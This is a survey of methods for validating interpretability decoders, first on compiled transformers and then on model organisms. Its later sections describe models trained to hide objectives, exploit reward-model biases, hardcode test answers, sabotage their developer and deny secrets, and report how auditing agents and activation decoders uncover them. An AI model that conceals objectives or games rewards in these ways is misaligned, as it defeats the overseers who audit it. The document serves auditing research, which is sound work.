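| Attention 1 (does nothing) | empty | empty |
| MLP 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | empty |
| Attention 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 (does nothing) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

A tester can score a decoder separately on each cell of this table, over many inputs. The selector prevs has no column because it is an attention pattern between positions, which a decoder of activations cannot read.

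The empty cells provide a negative control. Suppose the tester asks for the fraction at the last position just after MLP 1. The network hasn't computed it yet, so the decoder should answer that it isn't there. But a decoder that receives the activations from all four positions could answer 1/2 by counting the x's itself. If it does this reliably, its correct answers after Attention 2 are no longer evidence that it reads the network's result.

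A decoder that receives only the last position's activation can only guess how many earlier letters are x, because at this stage that activation contains only its own token and position. If the tester draws inputs at random from the letters x, a, b and c, exactly one of the three earlier letters is an x in 27 of 64 cases, so a decoder that always assumes one earlier x will be right 42% of the time. The tester should compare the decoder's score with 42% rather than with zero. The first position can't be used for this control because its fraction follows from its own token.

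The control doesn't work for is_x because the input embedding already has a dimension that is 1 wherever the token is x. Lindner and colleagues note that is_x contains essentially the same information. A probe for "this token is x" will therefore succeed, correctly, before MLP 1 has run. The duplicate is useful in another way, because after MLP 1 the network takes the flag from is_x, so the original dimension stays readable but no longer affects the output, much like the s₂ in the last latent tokens of Liang and Pan's model.

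Compilation also makes it easy to plant the kind of fault described earlier. If the first line also counts "a" as an x, the indicator on "x a c x" becomes 1, 1, 0, 1 and the output becomes 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. At the last position, a decoder that reads the network should report 3/4, while one that solves the intended task will report 1/2.

### Making the weights more realistic

Compiled weights are too easy to read to be a realistic test. Most are zero, and each variable has its own axis, so a person can read is_x from one number. Trained networks probably pack many features into overlapping directions (superposition). Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum bar, not full validation.

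Compiled networks were also compressed into fewer dimensions. The network for the fraction program was reduced from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. A compressed network for a sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each token's target position as a number, whereas the original stored it as a category. The compiler's labels no longer described the compressed network's activations exactly.

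Another early obstacle was a shortage of programs, since few people write RASP. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 programs with their compiled weights. GPT-4-turbo, then a leading language model, wrote correct code for only 57 of 101 test programs, and Thurnherr and Scheurer had to write many of the programs by hand. They recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because the compiled weights are so sparse that a method tuned on them might not work on trained weights.

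In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs. Their method uses interchange interventions, a form of patching that replaces an activation with one from the same network's run on another input. They make the same swap in the program and train the network to match the program's output. For example, if the fraction program runs on "x a c x" with the indicator from "a x x x", it outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The network should output the same values after the corresponding swap at the MLP assigned to is_x.

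This ordinary version only swaps components that have an assigned variable, so the others are free to do part of the work unnoticed. Strict interchange intervention training adds a penalty for that:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, M(b; V ← s))

Here y_b is the correct output for input b, and M(b; V ← s) is the network's output on b when an unassigned component V takes its activation from input s. This swap should not change the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until the models passed the tests for both kinds of swap on every validation input. Components outside the intended circuit often had large effects on the output without the strict penalty, but little effect with it.

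InterpBench contains 85 models derived from programs and one trained on indirect object identification. In that task, a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The weights of the strictly trained models are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained ones. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider this kind of replacement unreliable.

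The added realism makes decoders harder to test. The researcher knows which MLP computes is_x, but not which direction in the activation represents it. The strict penalty also applies only to effects on the output, so an unassigned attention head in the first layer could pass the number of x's forward without anything later using it. A decoder that reported the fraction there would fail the negative control despite being right. It seems better to run that control on the compiled network and use the strictly trained one to test whether the decoder finds variables that are present.

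Most current work on InterpBench tries to find circuits rather than decode their contents. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses InterpBench's models as ground truth, alongside circuits that researchers had identified in trained models such as GPT-2. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used InterpBench to train a single network that predicts the circuits of unseen models. Producing a network with a known algorithm is still far from routine. When the team applied strict training to 30 further programs to get more examples, only 8 of the resulting models passed their reconstruction check.

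### Agents that explain components

Gupta and colleagues wrote that InterpBench was not suitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions. In June 2026, Khan, Kohli and colleagues added the missing labels in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 of InterpBench's circuits, with 163 components in total. Most of the circuits are tiny, and the average is 1.94 components. They traced each component back to its RASP variable, wrote a short note on what it does, and gave it one of five role tags. In the fraction model, the MLP that computes is_x is an "indicator" and the attention head that computes the average is an "aggregator".

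The benchmark tests language-model agents, which can write and run code on the network. An agent receives the circuit and some input-output examples, but not the program or a description of the task. It has to tag each component, describe its role and explain what the whole circuit does. This task differs from rendering a single activation because the agent describes what a component does across all inputs.

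Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE that observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention, making up to three attempts per component. They ran it with four language models, and two of these, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the descriptions on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). Only the lower score counted, which limits the effect of a judge favouring its own answers. On a sample of 17 components, these scores agreed well with human ratings.

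| Model behind the agent | Correct role tags | Description quality | Correct task | Code runs without error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are because simple guessing rules can also score well. Of the 163 components, 72 are "mappers", so an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. The counts also suggest that the 43 attention heads are all aggregators or routers (32 and 11). If so, an agent could score 64% without looking at the activations by answering "aggregator" for every head and "mapper" for every MLP. Qwen's 67% is barely above that, which is consistent with its poor descriptions.

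The task scores have a similar weakness, because an agent can often work out the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's workflow. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same underlying model (76.7%), but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded it in 4. When the researchers removed HyVE's validation stage, Gemini's task score fell from 83% to 69%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 63% to 60%. They removed the observation stage in a separate run, so neither run measures how well an agent would do with the examples alone.

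Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The reference answers came from their own interventions rather than a program. Claude described 8 of 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, described 1 correctly and got 7 wrong, often because it treated a signal in the vocabulary projection as proof that a component mattered. This is only one circuit, but it shows that the ranking on small constructed models may not carry over to real ones.

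### More than one correct description

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction. They rewrite a small, conventionally trained transformer as a very long RASP-like program, then remove every part that makes little difference. They count a program as faithful if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs. For one four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this pruning shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3.

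The decompilation method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages on which models generalized from short training inputs to longer ones. It worked on none of the models that failed on longer inputs. A decompiled program could therefore provide labels for testing a decoder on naturally trained weights. These labels would be weaker than those from compiled models, since the program's predictions may differ from the model's in up to 10% of cases and another program might fit equally well.

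*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports cases where several circuits reproduce a model's behaviour without error, and where several algorithms match the same network perfectly under interventions. Perfect scores in strict training therefore show that the intended program is a valid description of the network, but not that it's the only one.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Sun and Toneva measured how much such differences show up in activations. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two detect duplicates by counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 networks for each program, all with at least 96% accuracy.

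They then compared a network's activations with those of another network and those of a variant running the same program. The score is 1 if the two are equally likely to be the closer match, and 0 if the variant is always closer. Networks with the same program scored high. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. So networks can behave almost identically while their activations differ greatly.

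A grader should therefore compare a rendering with the values inside the network, not only with its behaviour. Given 1, 2, 2 in a three-number version of the task, both kinds of network answer "false", but the rendering "It has sorted the list" is true of only one of them. But the grader should accept different wordings that give the same value on every input, such as "half the tokens so far are x" and "half the tokens so far are not x".

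The statement "There have been two x's so far" is harder to grade. At the last position of "x a c x", the final activation contains the fraction of tokens so far that are x (1/2) and the position (4), so a decoder can multiply them to get 2. The count is correct, but the network never computed it, so a grader has to decide in advance whether the test is about what can be recovered from the activation or what the network computed.

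### Which decoders this test bed suits

Linear probes fit these models best because they need no language, and the table of variables and layers gives exact labels for both success and failure. Lindner and colleagues suggest this use. The equivalent of vocabulary projection works only for the final result. In the fraction network, the output layer reads only frac_prevs, so projecting an activation through it will never show is_x, even where is_x is present. Agents that explain components suit the labelled InterpBench circuits, provided the tester includes, as a baseline, an agent that sees only the examples.

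The test bed is a poor fit for decoders of latent tokens because a compiled program runs in a single pass and never feeds a vector back as its next input. It is also unsuitable for activation oracles and natural language autoencoders in their usual form, because they start from a copy of the target model and a copy of the fraction network can only output fractions. A tester could train a separate language model to read the 14 numbers, but a good score would be weak evidence about a verbalizer that shares its target's weights.

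*Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) offers a possible way round this. Vergara-Browne and Soto trained a pretrained language model to run three RASP algorithms, and found that part of its activation could be decoded into the program's variables. A verbalizer copied from such a model could use language, and the tester would know some of what the verbalizer should find. The tester would still have to check that the model relies on those variables and doesn't solve the task by some method it already had. The paper's evidence for this is indirect: the model did better than the baseline on inputs unlike its training data.

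## Models trained to hold a hidden objective or secret

Unlike compiled networks, model organisms are ordinary language models, so activation oracles and NLAs can be used on them in their usual form. Researchers train a secret or hidden objective into the model, then test whether the decoder, or an auditor using the decoder, finds it.

### Implanting a trait and confirming that it took hold

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 organisms for *AuditBench*, covering the main ways to implant a trait. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each time with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's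 interests in policy discussions.

Half of the organisms learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These models adopted the behaviour even though they saw only descriptions of it and no demonstrations.

Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make a decoder unnecessary. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that produced admissions and had another language model rewrite the responses without the admissions. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten responses. Others were also given the original admissions as examples to avoid, which made them admit less. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways to implant them and two kinds of concealment training gives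 56 models.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that the behaviours had persisted by running each model through 50 scenarios and counting how often a grader scored the behaviour at least 5 out of 10. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did. They also measured how often each model admitted the behaviour on prompts left out of the concealment training.

When a trait is meant to appear only with a trigger, researchers also need to check how often it appears without the trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this for medical models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They trained one model to prefer a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, then measured how often it chose this diagnosis after they removed the trigger from the question. If a model gives the diagnosis to everyone, it has no gender bias, so a decoder that reports no gender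 bias is correct.

Implanted knowledge can also be less robust than it looks. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then asked an activation oracle for details such as a person's favourite food. The models were given only the person's name, so text inversion couldn't supply the answer. The oracles got about 14% right on three open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, against about 5% for untrained copies of the open models. But the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly and did little better than chance on yes/no versions. Some of the oracles' errors may therefore involve facts missing from the activations they received.

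### Keeping the test blind

A decoder trained on the secret can repeat it without using the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by training each oracle only on activations from the original model, then applying it to the fine-tuned versions without further training.

The auditor also has to be blind to the hidden objective. A human can play the same auditing game only once, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced human auditors with language-model agents, which can start each run from the same state. An agent's training data may still include the paper that describes the model organism, and the agent may benefit from having been tuned on the organism it will audit. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they developed and tested their agent on the same organism. Sheshadri and colleagues limited this problem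 by refining their tools on only 12 of their 56 models.

The question can also give away part of the answer. Asking an oracle "What is the secret word?" reveals that there is a secret and that it is a word. An auditor of a real model would know neither fact.

### The audit of a reward-model sycophant

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit a model organism from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second network that rates responses. This organism, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, has a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models.

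The model acquired the objective in two stages. It first trained on a corpus that included synthetic documents about an invented academic paper, attributed to a University of Oxford research group. The paper lists 52 biases that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of the biases in its responses and to conceal this. If it also acts on the five left out of this training, it has probably learned the general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

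To win, an audit report has to establish the root cause of the model's quirks, which is that the model knows of certain biases as a documented phenomenon and exploits them. An auditor who only notices chocolate in an omelette has found a quirk but not the objective.

Three of four human teams found the objective in the original game. Bricken and colleagues' agent found it in 13% of single runs, and in 42% when a further agent combined the findings of many parallel runs. Their agents did well with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a weighted sum of learned features, but only if the autoencoder had been trained on the organism's own data. It failed if the training corpus left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search text that revealed the objective.

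Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and their sparse autoencoder on generic text to rule this out. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of Marks and colleagues' paper. The agent could always prompt the organism, and they varied its other tools and the training data it could search.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
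| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Agent can find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| First-stage corpus only | No benefit, since search alone does well | No reliable improvement |
| Data from both stages | Higher win rate | No reliable improvement |

The main result is that the agent succeeded without training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical successful run, the agent got the organism to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

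Agents did better with the first-stage corpus alone than with all the data. They seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stage, so they searched there when they could. With only the first-stage corpus, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

The NLA mainly helped agents connect a quirk they had already seen to its root cause, which is harder to find from conversation than the quirk itself. It did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

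### How far the grading can be trusted

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports against a rubric. Bricken and colleagues' rubric had given too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals instead of its training data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to credit evidence from the internals. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades agreed with theirs. They then applied the rubric to every run without further changes.

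Freezing the rubric prevents later adjustments in favour of one tool. But agreement on the 22 reports is weak evidence that the grader is accurate, because the rubric was tuned to produce that agreement. A second batch of hand-graded reports that weren't used in the tuning would measure the grader's accuracy properly.

The added clause is reasonable, but it favours the NLA. A report can now win by citing internals in which the model labels its behaviour as reward-model bias, and the NLA produces sentences of this kind. The rubric therefore can't detect when the NLA's description of the activation was wrong but happened to match the known answer.

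### The choice of layer and of starting weights

The NLA in the audit read a layer just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. Lindsey and colleagues had not found reward-model-bias features at later layers either, so the omission may have been correct.

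This matters for whether the audit was blind, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a depth of two-thirds for the NLAs in their general evaluations. An auditor who followed that default on an unfamiliar model would have missed the root cause. The audit shows that an NLA can find the objective at a layer where earlier work had found it. Without such earlier work, an auditor would have to try several layers and train an NLA for each.

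The starting weights are a more serious confound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized the NLA from the organism, as they would for a production model. The NLA's training data contained nothing about the Oxford paper, but its initial weights already encoded knowledge of it. Given an activation that contains only "chocolate in a recipe", the verbalizer could add "a known reward-model bias" from its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret their result as NLA training drawing out the organism's latent knowledge, but that interpretation fits equally well whether the verbalizer read the knowledge from the activation or supplied it from its weights.

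Whether a tool gets the knowledge from the organism's weights or from the activation matters a lot for validating the decoder, because the description is supposed to be about the activation. It may not matter much to an auditor, since the organism does have this knowledge and a tool that gets it out of the weights has still found the root cause.

Results from the later layer are some evidence against the memory explanation. The NLAs for that layer presumably started from the same weights, but their descriptions didn't include the phrase even when they included individual biases. A more direct control would be to run the organism's NLA on activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 as it writes a chocolate recipe. The ordinary model never saw the Oxford documents, so if the description still included a known bias, the phrase would have to come from the verbalizer. A tester could also start an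 NLA from the ordinary model and apply it to the organism. This seems feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully.

Starting from the organism could also cause the opposite problem. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) suggests that oracles trained on models that conceal something can fail to report it.

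### Activation oracles on smaller secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds of organism from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025):

- Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it.
- Other versions of Gemma 2 9B answer first-person questions as if the user were of one particular gender, but deny having this information.
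- A version of Llama 3.3 70B receives an extra instruction in base64, a standard way to encode text, and follows it without revealing it.

The researchers took activations from prompts that had failed to extract the secret, fed them to the oracle, and asked it one direct question. They wrote two versions of the question for each task and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

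The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. It scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52% for the best such method. Base64 is easy to reverse, so a decoder could in principle recover the encoded string and decode it itself. The gender task has only two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. An oracle trained only on questions about the assistant's instructions scored 91% on the gender task at its best learning rate, but 65% at its second best.

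Although 21% is a large improvement, the oracle is still usually wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses incorrectly, and they did not train it to express uncertainty. An auditor who received the word "moon" from one query would have little reason to believe it.

The oracle compares less favourably with methods that use only prompts. It matched or beat them on two of the three tasks, but they did better on the encoded instruction. The best of these methods had the organism write the user's next message, starting with words like "The secret is".

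Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracle on six models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, and passed its answer to an auditing agent. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each model. The rubric gives 2 for identifying the subject of the training data and more for noticing that the model is misaligned in general. But only one of the six models was misaligned in general, so it is unclear whether a higher score was possible for the other five.

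### Comparing tools on many organisms

AuditBench can show whether such results depend on the model organism. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour in each run. A run succeeded if a grader judged any of the guesses right.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
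| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the response, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of these three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (adding a vector to the activations) | 22.3% |

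The three best tools use only prompts and responses. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate in one setting, from 40.2% to 46.9%, on models that learned from synthetic documents and had the weaker concealment training. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger concealment training. Activation oracles were among the better activation-based tools and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while vocabulary projection and sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

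Results for individual models vary much more than these averages. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. With synthetic documents and the weaker concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. No activation-based tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers, but having that model write user messages did, because it wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic.

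An auditing agent can have a low success rate even when the decoder works. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent doesn't use it well. On a model that hardcodes answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions. Agents also followed false leads, since models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. A test of a decoder should therefore grade its raw output separately from the agent's final report.

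Allowing ten guesses inflates the success rates. An agent that always submitted a list including flattery, deference to users, emotional attachment and self-promotion would be right for 4 of the 14 behaviours without any access to the models, so the baseline for the 35.5% is 29%. The rule also ignores up to nine wrong guesses per run, so the success rates reveal little about false alarms. Testing harmless models measures these better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But two is a small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

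### Whether narrow training makes the secret too easy to find

Nearly all of these model organisms come from fine-tuning on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, October 2025) showed that such training changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to that subject.

One study ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a fine-tuned model and the original, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. It then decoded these differences into words using vocabulary projection and Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records the model's next word. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on only number sequences, and its differences decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the fine-tuned models, 20% to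 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words at the best token position were relevant to the training data. Adding such a difference to a fine-tuned model's activations also made it write text similar to its training data.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent and graded its description of each of 33 organisms from 1 to 5, where 2 means it identified the broad objective. When the agent could also ask the models five questions, it scored at least 2 for 91% of organisms and at least 4 for 30%. An agent with 50 questions but no activation results reached those scores for 39% and 1% of organisms. With the activation results and no questions, the agent scored at least 2 for 82%.

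A decoder can use such a trace to pass a test for the hidden trait without reading any reasoning. If it outputs "cats" for every activation of the cat-loving model, it will pass, but its output doesn't show what the model is computing on a given prompt. The obvious control is to run the decoder on the model's activations for unrelated text. If the trait appears there as often as on relevant prompts, the decoder has detected a trace left by training.

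This control would be informative for the NLA audit. Before running the agents, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the NLA on nine prompts, and terms about reward models appeared even on general ones such as "What is your hidden goal?". That question could reasonably elicit the objective, so the control would need unrelated text that shouldn't elicit it, such as an encyclopedia article about glaciers.

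Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its training error by always representing baking a little. When they removed the trace, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, as expected, and two of the three got better at predicting unrelated text. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no trace, so models with real post-training are probably harder to read than these organisms.

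Adding unrelated text to the training data weakens the trace. When the data contained as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, no agent averaged above 2, but the models also learned the implanted facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word and gender models were already trained on 90% general chat data, and their bad-advice models on 50%. This mixing may be one reason the secret word was so hard to find.

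### Measuring how natural an organism is

Wang and colleagues turned these concerns into measurements that a tester can make before using an organism. They compare it with its original model on two measures of naturalness:

- **Response classifiability** is how often a judge can tell which model wrote a solution. Both models solve school maths problems, and the judge sees a few labelled solutions before it classifies new ones. A natural organism scores 50%, the same as guessing.
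- **Activation detectability** repeats Minder and colleagues' procedure. Patchscope produces 20 words at each of five positions, and a judge marks which are relevant to the implanted behaviour. If 12 of the 100 words are about baking, a baking organism scores 12%. A natural organism scores 0%.

They also check general knowledge and ordinary conversation quality, because a model organism with damaged abilities is a poor stand-in for a capable model.

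Training choices affect these scores even when the implanted behaviour is equally strong. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate target responses, did more damage than direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to prefer one response over another. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 released organisms with DPO and recovered much of the naturalness that supervised fine-tuning had removed. In their own medical models, DPO also preserved more medical knowledge than supervised fine-tuning did.

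Their other recommendation is to move the trained weights part of the way back to the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

The value q sets how much of its training the organism keeps, from none at q = 0 (the original model) to all of it at q = 1. For one model with an age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. Lowering q brought the measures of naturalness and ability closer to the original model's, but at q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak for the model to count as an organism.

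Wang and colleagues disagree with Minder and colleagues about mixing in chat data. Mixing made the written reasoning of Wang and colleagues' medical models easier to tell apart in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the style of the chat data. In one case, 11.1% of solutions used bullet points, against 1.5% for the original model. These models had almost no readable trace before mixing, so there was nothing for it to fix. The two findings are compatible if the tester measures the trace first and adds unrelated data only when there is one.

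More natural organisms are sometimes easier to audit. In 19 small organisms with harmless quirks, vocabulary projection worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Among the medical models, auditing revealed more about organisms with a race bias if they had kept more medical knowledge, but less about those with a gender bias if they had kept more of their conversational ability. Poor training can therefore make a decoder look better or worse than it is. These results are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that naturalness causes the difference.

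Their survey of earlier organisms lists only a measurement of the target behaviour for Marks and colleagues' reward-model sycophant. It lists the same for AuditBench, although Sheshadri and colleagues also mention checks on instruction-following. Until someone measures the trace in the reward-model sycophant, it will be hard to say how much of the NLA's success depended on the objective being unusually easy to read.

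## Scoring a free-text decoding claim by claim

The grader in the reward-model audit could accept a description that matched the known answer but was wrong about the activation. In a finer method, the tester splits the description into claims, judges whether each one is true, and checks whether the reconstructed activation depends on it.

### Extracting claims and judging them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract from its output the claims that the text could confirm or refute. Haiku graded each claim as true or false and recorded how specific it was. For a passage about Korean historical records, the claim that it concerned the Joseon dynasty was true, but the claim that it mentioned a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* was false. Haiku sometimes misjudged claims, so a tester should also grade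 a sample by hand.

The tester first has to decide what each claim describes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes claims about the input, the activation, and the model's whole computation. Most published truth rates cover only claims about the input, which are the easiest to check and the least interesting.

A truth rate also rewards vagueness, because "the model is processing text" is always true. Denamganaï therefore defines the informativeness of a claim c as

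I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations that c is true of. With logarithms to base 2, a claim that is true of every activation scores 0, one that is true of half scores 1, and one that is true of 1 in 1,024 scores 10.

When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an NLA for true claims and penalized it for false ones throughout training, its descriptions became vague and hedged. Using the reward only for an extra 50 steps at the end made the claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere, although the NLA got worse at reporting concepts injected into the activations.

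### Measuring whether a claim is grounded

Dingeto, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests grounding by flipping one claim to a different value, leaving the rest of the description alone, and running both versions through the reconstructor. The score for a description starts from the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and the real activation:

r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to. So r is 0 for a reconstruction no better than a mismatched one and 1 for a perfect one. The grounding of a claim c in a description z is the drop in r after the flip:

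Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

The claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.05.

Suppose a description of an activation from Carmen's problem mentions sudokus, and the tester changes this to chess puzzles. If the floor is 0.50 and the original cosine is 0.92, r is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. If the cosine after the flip is 0.915, r is 0.415/0.50 = 0.83. This drop of 0.01 is below the threshold, so the claim is scored as ungrounded even though it is true. If the cosine had instead fallen to 0.88, r would have dropped by 0.08 to 0.76, and the claim would have been scored as grounded.

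The flip has to change only the claim. Gemma-4-12B produced valid edits 99.3% of the time, while another language model that Dingeto tried as an editor did so only 68.4% of the time, mostly because it also rewrote surrounding text, and this inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. Mismatched activations have to come from a different document. In a related control, Dingeto first used the neighbouring activation in the dataset, which often came from the same document, and the control scored above chance.

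A claim can be true or false, and grounded or ungrounded. Dingeto's sandbox of template stories contains an example of each combination. In one story, Mia takes a compass to a forest, then juggles and finds a bead. The activation comes from a point in the text after the compass is mentioned and before the juggling.

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | "forest" (drop of 0.32) | "Mia" (drop of 0.01) |
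| False | "mirror" instead of compass (drop of 0.11) | "shell" instead of bead (drop of 0.00) |

The "forest" example comes from a model with special training, which is described below. The others come from a model with standard training.

A tester hopes to find claims that are true and grounded. A true but ungrounded claim may be a lucky guess. One description correctly had Mia juggling, although the model hadn't reached that part of the story, and flipping the word made no difference. The claim may also be based on the activation but repeated elsewhere in the description, so that one flip removes little information. A false, ungrounded claim is ordinary confabulation. A false, grounded claim is more worrying because the word helps the reconstructor but would mislead a human reader.

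### An audit of a released NLA

Dingeto applied the flip test to a publicly released NLA for layer 20 of the open language model Qwen-2.5-7B. On web text, its descriptions had an average r of 0.84. But of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and only 4.2% at 0.02.

These figures are lower bounds because the reconstruction score can miss information that is present. One control added candidate topics to a description and ranked them by reconstruction score. This identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

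The 2% is a share of all claims, both true and false. In a related sampling experiment on this NLA, about 75% of claims were false, and flipping a false claim ideally shouldn't matter, so low grounding is partly what we would expect from a good reconstructor. But if the same share of claims is false here, at most about 8% of the true claims were grounded. That upper bound assumes every grounded claim was true, which gives 2.1 grounded claims out of the 25 true ones in every 100.

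The reconstruction depends mostly on the gist. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of the score, but masking their content words left only 4%. Linear probes also recovered the gist of the input from a single activation about three times as accurately as specific facts. Many of the details therefore seem to be missing from the activation, and a verbalizer can only produce them by guessing.

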